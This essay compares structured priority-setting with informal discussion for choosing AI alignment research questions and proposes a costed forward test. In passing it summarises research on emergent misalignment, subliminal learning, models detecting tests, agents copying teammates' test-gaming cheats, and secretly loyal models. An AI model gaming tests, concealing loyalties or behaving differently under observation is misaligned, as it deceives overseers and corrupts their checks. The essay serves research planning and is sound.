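A funder that has agreed in advance to pay for work on the listed questions is more useful than one that receives the list afterwards. The type 2 diabetes partnership approached outside organisations at the start with joint funding calls in mind. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a British public funder, has offered a rolling call tied to the partnerships' priorities, advertised in Health and Care Research Wales' *2025/331 NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity*. A rolling call suits neglected questions because researchers new to a subject may need time to prepare.

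Funding alone may not be enough to get priority questions studied. Staley and colleagues heard of funding calls that drew a poor response, apparently because too few researchers had the skills or the interest. One charity had too few researchers working on prevention, so it held an international workshop to plan the work. Another funder wrote a call without consulting anyone from the partnership, and worded it so badly that nobody could put together a proposal.

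Some interviewees also worried that researchers would squeeze a favourite project into a broad priority to get the money. Funders could ask applicants which part of the question their study would answer, then have someone who helped to write the question check the reply. They should also keep some money for work outside the priorities. None of the charities interviewed funded only James Lind priorities, and one partnership leader pointed out that patients and clinicians would never raise some basic science questions that could turn out to be crucial.

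### Narrower questions

Broad agendas can put funders off. *How can we improve priority-setting for investments in health research?* (Khan, Rahman-Shepherd and colleagues, 2019) includes a complaint from a funder of tuberculosis research about global agendas that cost billions of dollars. The funder could discuss a project costing $25 million or $100 million, but thought that a request for $6 billion scared people away. Some of the 24 people interviewed for the paper wanted organisers to say openly which research should have a lower priority, although they recognised that this was politically difficult.

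PERUKI's new list has the same weakness. Its second priority is how best to assess, manage, support and safely discharge children with mental health conditions, a question no single study could answer. Sloane and colleagues attribute such breadth to merging questions, and acknowledge that broad questions may cause problems when researchers apply for grants.

People who narrow a question can also change its meaning. A partnership on young people's mental health asked how parenting styles affect the results of treatment. Funders seemed to take this as a question about how parents' own mental illness affects their children, which researchers had already studied a good deal. The NIHR responded to a priority about continence problems in disabled children by asking for a survey of health service practice. Parents pointed out that the survey would miss everything families did for themselves. The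 researchers included families' own practices in their successful application, and two of the parents joined the study as co-investigators.

Alignment organisers could publish each broad priority with two or three studies that a small team could start, listing each study's rough cost and the data or model access it needs. The people who submitted the question should check the studies and these details before publication. If they submitted it anonymously, the organisers can at least print their original words beside the new version of the question.

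### A date for review

*How should multiple myeloma research change in a patient-oriented world?* points out that there are no guidelines on how often to update a list of priority questions. PERUKI waited about ten years to update its list, and Sloane and colleagues say in one place that the new list will guide research for at least five years and in another that it will guide research for the next decade. A year is a more realistic interval for alignment, and the organisers of the Singapore Consensus have already produced a new edition that quickly.

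At the review, the owner should recount the existing work on each question and remove any question that research has answered or that new models have made irrelevant. Before keeping a question that has drawn no new work, the owner should ask the people best placed to study it why they haven't.

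## Comparing structured methods with informal discussion in alignment

Nobody in alignment has run a priority-setting exercise alongside informal discussion to see which finds better questions. The closest evidence is the history of problems that the field took up late, which can show where each method succeeded or failed but not how often.

### Six problems that gained attention late

Three of the six problems are old ideas. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which underlies today's concern about AI automating AI research. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that behaves well during testing so that people will release it. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

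The other three came out of experiments on language models. Emergent misalignment means that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025, after models they had trained to write insecure code began praising Nazis, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Subliminal learning means that a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by a model with that preference. Finally, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. Three other studies from 2026 had already found that they can,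 including one that Paglieri and colleagues posted in September.

The table compares these problems with the problem list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), the section headings of *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), and the 105 research areas in the IAPS survey.

| Problem | Early clear statement | How people found it | 2021 list | 2024 list | IAPS list |
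|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Betley and colleagues, 2025 | Accident | No | Broad heading on fine-tuning | Broad area on fine-tuning |
| Subliminal learning | Cloud and colleagues, 2025 | Experiment | No | No | At most, part of multi-agent security |
| Models noticing tests | Bostrom, 2014 | Theory | Yes | Broad heading on monitoring agents | Yes, ranked third |
| Cheating that spreads among agents | Paglieri and colleagues, 2026 | Experiment | Cheating, but not its spread | Broad heading on multi-agent safety | Broad areas on multi-agent interaction |
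| Automation of AI research | Good, 1965 | Theory | No | No | Yes, but unranked |
| Concentration of power | OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Policy debate | Only companies' motives | Related topics, such as inequality | Yes, but unranked |

All six problems in this table are ones that people eventually noticed, so the table can't show what both routes missed. In hindsight, broad headings also make the lists look more predictive than they were. The 2024 heading "Finetuning Misgeneralizes in Unpredictable Ways" would fit almost any surprise from fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. A fairer check would mix the six problems with worries that came to nothing, then ask people who don't know which is which to match them all to the lists. If the false alarms matched as often as the real problems, the matches would be little evidence of foresight.

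Opinions about the six may also change. *Subliminal learning* is already in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Cloud's team also found the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, which presumably did not use LoRA, so the dispute may be about how far the effect extends in language models. Emergent misalignment has held up better, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad yet uneven, with some questions producing far more bad behaviour than others.

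### Questions a panel could have asked

Researchers could have listed four of the six problems without any new experiment, and they mostly did. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues warned that advanced models might learn to behave differently when someone was monitoring them. Their examples were simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" under observation and Volkswagen cars that evaded emissions tests. Then in March 2024 an Anthropic employee posted that during a routine test, the company's Claude 3 Opus had suggested that somebody might have planted a sentence about pizza toppings to see whether it was paying attention.

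Respondents to the IAPS survey ranked tests for deception and situational awareness third, but the worry behind these tests was already well known. The question came from theory, and the first striking example spread through informal discussion. The survey added a comparison with other research, which a funder may need even when the question is familiar, though the comparison was based on only four people's ratings.

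O'Brien and colleagues listed the automation of AI research and the concentration of power but received too few ratings to rank them, so better methods of generating questions would not have helped in these two cases.

Selection rules can also filter out known problems. Anwar and colleagues prioritized challenges that were "not speculative" and were ready for research. This was sensible because they wrote mainly for junior researchers looking for a topic and sized each question for a dissertation. But a worry about something that hasn't happened yet will usually fail such a test, however long people have had it.

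Power concentration also shows how much the wording of a research area matters. The IAPS list described the area as research on decentralised governance, open-source contributions and fair allocation of resources. Later forum posts discussed a more specific question, whether one person could use AI to seize control. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025) and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (May 2026) both link to the LessWrong version of *Subliminal Learning*. A secretly loyal model covertly serves a particular person or group, and hidden traits in training data might be a way to make one. Through informal discussion, people connected a new experimental result to an old political worry within three months. A funder who saw a high score for the IAPS area would have learned little about secret loyalties, because the description didn't mention them.

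The spread of cheating falls between the two groups. One chapter title in the 2024 list, "Multi-Agent Safety Is Not Assured by Single-Agent Safety", is close to what Vaid concluded more than two years later. A panel could easily have asked whether agents copy one another's cheating, but the answer would have been much harder to guess.

Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete properly. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when agents saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected, 59 of 172 cheated.

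One sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, mattered a great deal. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading it, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without that sentence. A panel seems unlikely to propose studying such a sentence as a research priority.

The results also varied in ways that a panel would have struggled to predict. In 84 attempts where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it never cheated and always reported the faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but on a second all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem, so nobody yet knows how common the effect is in other kinds of work.

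The field was not necessarily slow to study this problem. Vaid describes the widespread use of large agent teams as a development of the past few months, and an experiment in 2024 would have needed models that could work in such teams. A structured exercise could have helped by naming an event that would signal when to study the question, such as a major company first using hundreds of agents on one task. Researchers could then have prepared an experiment before that event.

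### Results that only an experiment revealed

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of a problem that no vote would have found. Researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, were studying how well models understand themselves. They had trained a model on risky decisions and found that it described itself as "risk-seeking", although the training data never used the word "risk". They then trained models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Quanta Magazine reports that when they asked one of these models to rate itself out of 100, it gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40.

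Betley mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused. The researchers then tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, and got malicious answers, which Betley called "a totally accidental finding". The models gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set.

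Experts don't seem to have predicted emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, the director of Truthful AI, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory that predicted it. His team also ran a small survey that asked people to predict the result without revealing it, and the respondents did not expect it. The nearest precursor may be Cleo Nardo's 2023 LessWrong post *The Waluigi Effect*, which argued that training a chatbot to have a good trait makes its opposite easier to bring out. The post did not predict that training on insecure code would produce a model that praises Nazis.

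Subliminal learning has a similar history. Cloud's team proved that if a teacher and a student model start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. In a comment on the forum post, one team member wrote that he would not have predicted the experimental results from the theorem alone. He had also asked two leading AI models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, an abstract version of the question, and both answers contradicted the theorem. An organiser who had used those models to propose or screen questions would probably have missed this one.

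Cloud and colleagues point to a well-known older paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues on distillation, or training one model to imitate another. In one experiment, a student model learned to recognise handwritten 3s although the researchers had left every 3 out of its training data. This clue could have led someone to ask what else might pass from teacher to student unnoticed. But many papers contain clues, and researchers can tell which ones were worth following only in hindsight.

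A respondent to the IAPS survey anticipated the general difficulty, commenting that it may be feasible to detect capabilities researchers already suspect but much harder to find unexpected ones. The survey did include a relevant area, how fine-tuning changes a model, but it came 28th of the 76 ranked areas, so a funder who read only the top 15 would have missed it.

A structured exercise could still help with such problems by collecting unexplained results instead of finished questions. An evaluator asked about a result they couldn't interpret might mention a model that rates its own alignment at 40 out of 100. Evans describes another example. His team trained a model on nineteenth-century bird names and found that it began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The team also made this discovery by accident, while trying to understand other odd findings.

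The exercise could also recommend funding for open-ended searches. The 2021 list did this when it urged large research groups to scan models for capabilities that nobody had yet observed and to look for new ways in which models fail. This is a good use for a list, because the funding supports the conditions for accidental discoveries without requiring anyone to predict them.

These cases favour informal research, but less strongly than they seem to. Betley, Sztyber-Betley and Evans were all on the team that reported subliminal learning, so the two clearest successes of curiosity-led experiments came from overlapping groups. Funding a few groups that are good at following up odd results might achieve more than changing how the whole field chooses its questions. Also, nobody has counted the teams that followed an odd result for months and found nothing.

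### Practical differences between the two routes

The two routes differ most clearly in speed. O'Brien's team began consulting experts in late October 2024 and published the IAPS results about seven months later, in May 2025. The three-round Delphi study of AI risks took about nine months from its first ratings to its report. Truthful AI reported its risk-taking experiment in January 2025 and emergent misalignment in February, during the last weeks of the IAPS survey. By June, researchers at Imperial College London had produced stronger effects with bad medical advice and other harmful data, and OpenAI had proposed an explanation. A group that waited for a ranking before starting would have missed most of this work.

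Speed matters less for long-standing questions. Seven months is a small delay for a worry that Good described in 1965, and it could be worth it if a careful exercise finally gets enough people to assess that worry. An organiser could therefore use a quick procedure for unexplained results and a slower one for long-standing questions. Keeping the same panel and evidence map between rounds might cut the quick procedure to about two months.

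The total time people spend on a structured exercise depends mostly on whether they have to meet. The IAPS questionnaire told respondents to allow about ten minutes for each category. The average respondent rated about ten areas, roughly two categories' worth, so all 53 together spent less than 20 hours. The eight people who designed the survey and wrote it up did most of the work. By contrast, the 44 participants in the two-day conservation workshop spent a total of 88 working days.

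Informal discussion also takes time, though nobody totals it. If 500 researchers each spent two hours a week reading posts about what to work on, they would spend 1,000 hours a week, more than the conservation workshop took in total. But most of them would keep reading during a priority-setting exercise, so the time spent on the exercise would come on top of that reading.

Both routes also draw on a small group of people who often share employers and funders. This reduces the value of adding raters. Suppose each rater's error has the same variance, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. An average of *n* such raters is only as accurate as an average of

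*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 50 raters and a correlation of 0.2, this is 50/10.8, or fewer than five. Adding more raters of the same kind can never raise the figure above 1/*ρ*, which is five in this example. Nobody has measured the correlation among alignment researchers, but the formula shows why ten people from outside the usual organisations could be worth more than another hundred from inside. Informal discussion probably makes the correlation higher, because people hear one another's views before forming their own.

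Confidential work is difficult for both structured methods and informal discussion. Evans describes "helpful-only" models, which AI companies train to answer every request so they can measure what a model could do without safeguards. Some of Anthropic's turned out to be partly misaligned, which the company had not intended and did not know at first. Outsiders could hardly have suggested this problem, because they don't have access to such models. Secrecy also slows the work that follows a discovery. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

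An anonymous form would let company staff ask "Does removing a model's refusals change its other values?" without naming a model. Forum posts can also be anonymous, but an organiser can promise that only one person will see the original submission, and can ask several companies at once so that a question doesn't reveal which company it came from.

Finally, people have reasons to favour their own subject. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because their survey was anonymous, and they suggest that future surveys ask respondents to state their areas of expertise. An organiser could then calculate each score with and without the specialists. People who write problem lists face the same temptation, usually with nobody to check them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) rates 12 problems, mostly from the 2021 list, from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability.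 Seven have the maximum for neglectedness, so that score doesn't help a reader choose among them. All seven may have deserved it, and the paper calls its values rough estimates.

### A forward test of both routes

Looking back can't settle which route finds better questions, because people already know which problems became important. A forward test would fix the questions first and judge the results later. It could work like this:

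1. **Collect questions over the same two months.** One team runs a structured exercise with an open call, an evidence check and private scoring. Another team gathers questions that informal discussion has favoured, such as those in highly rated forum posts, funders' calls and mentors' project lists.
2. **Apply the same limit on existing work.** The organisers remove any question that already has more than a set number of studies, whichever route it came from. They set aside questions that appear on both lists.
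3. **Strip the origin.** An editor who takes no other part rewrites every question in the same format and at the same length. A few outsiders then try to guess where each came from. If they do much better than chance, the editor tries again.
4. **Draw 100 questions from each route and give equal grants.** Each question gets $25,000. The organisers recruit researchers first, ask which subjects they can work on, and assign them suitable questions at random, so that the best researchers don't all end up on one side.
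5. **Judge the results blind after 12 and 24 months.** Three judges read each report without knowing the route. At least one of them should work outside alignment research, for example at a company that deploys models.

The grants are necessary because first impressions of an idea can be wrong. In the Stanford study of research ideas, reviewers scored AI-generated ideas highly, but those ideas lost much of their advantage over human ideas once researchers carried them out.

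The organisers should define success before they collect any questions. They might count a project as successful if at least two of the three judges agree that its result gives a developer, evaluator or funder good reason to do something differently. Convincing negative results should count, and so should discoveries that have little to do with the original question, since Truthful AI found emergent misalignment while studying self-awareness. The organisers should also name the 24-month judgment as the main result in advance. Otherwise they would have two chances to find a difference and could report the more flattering result.

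The number of questions depends on how large a difference the test needs to detect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two routes' true success rates and *p̄* their average. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of questions per route is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

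Suppose one route succeeds 10% of the time and the other 25%, so *p̄* is 0.175. The first term in the brackets is about 1.05 and the second about 0.44. Their sum squared is 2.24, and dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives about 100 questions per route. Smaller differences need many more:

| Success rates | Questions per route |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 25% | 100 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
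| 10% and 15% | about 690 |

If one project in ten never delivers a report, the organisers would need about 111 questions per route to get 100 reports. Grants for 100 questions per route would cost $5 million, about 0.5% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving was on track to commit to AI safety work in 2026. Judging would add relatively little. If each judge spent an hour on each report at both dates, the total would be 1,200 hours.

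For another $2.5 million, the organisers could add 100 questions drawn at random from those the structured panel rejected. Comparing these with the questions the panel chose would show whether its scoring improved on the open call. The ten-year review of the conservation scan lacked such a comparison.

The test has a serious weakness because most of the value of research may come from a few exceptional results. Suppose that 1% of the questions from one route and 2% from the other led to something as important as emergent misalignment. The second route would be twice as good, but the test would need about 2,300 questions per route to detect the difference. Organisers should ask the judges to describe any exceptional result in detail, but one or two such results would not prove anything about the route.

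Small grants also suit some problems better than others. A researcher can fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples for much less than $25,000, but can't do much about the concentration of power for that amount. The organisers could limit both lists to questions that a small grant could at least begin to answer, but the result would then apply only to such questions.

### A cheaper version

If $5 million is too much, the field could run a similar comparison without grants. The organisers would collect 100 questions by each route, rewrite them all in the same style, and put the list in a dated, sealed file. After 24 months, two readers who don't know which route each question came from would record whether anybody had studied it and whether the result met the same definition of success. If each reader spent two hours per question, the work would take 800 hours and cost $40,000 at $50 an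 hour.

This version measures how well each route predicts useful research, not how useful its questions would be if people studied them. An excellent question that nobody studies would count as a failure. The measure also favours informal discussion, because people often talk about a question when they are about to work on it. Sealing the list stops it from causing the research it is supposed to predict, but also keeps good questions from researchers for two years. The organisers should therefore publish any question that seems urgent and leave it out of the comparison.

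Training programmes could help with the questions nobody works on. They already pay newcomers to work on a question for several months, so some mentors might let participants draw one at random from a mixed list. With 30 projects per route, counting successes would give only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 25%. Having judges score each project from 1 to 10 would give more information. If scores typically varied by about two points from project to project, the same 60 projects would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 points between the routes. The projects would also provide a first estimate of the real success rates, which anyone planning the full test would need because the 10% and 25% figures are guesses.
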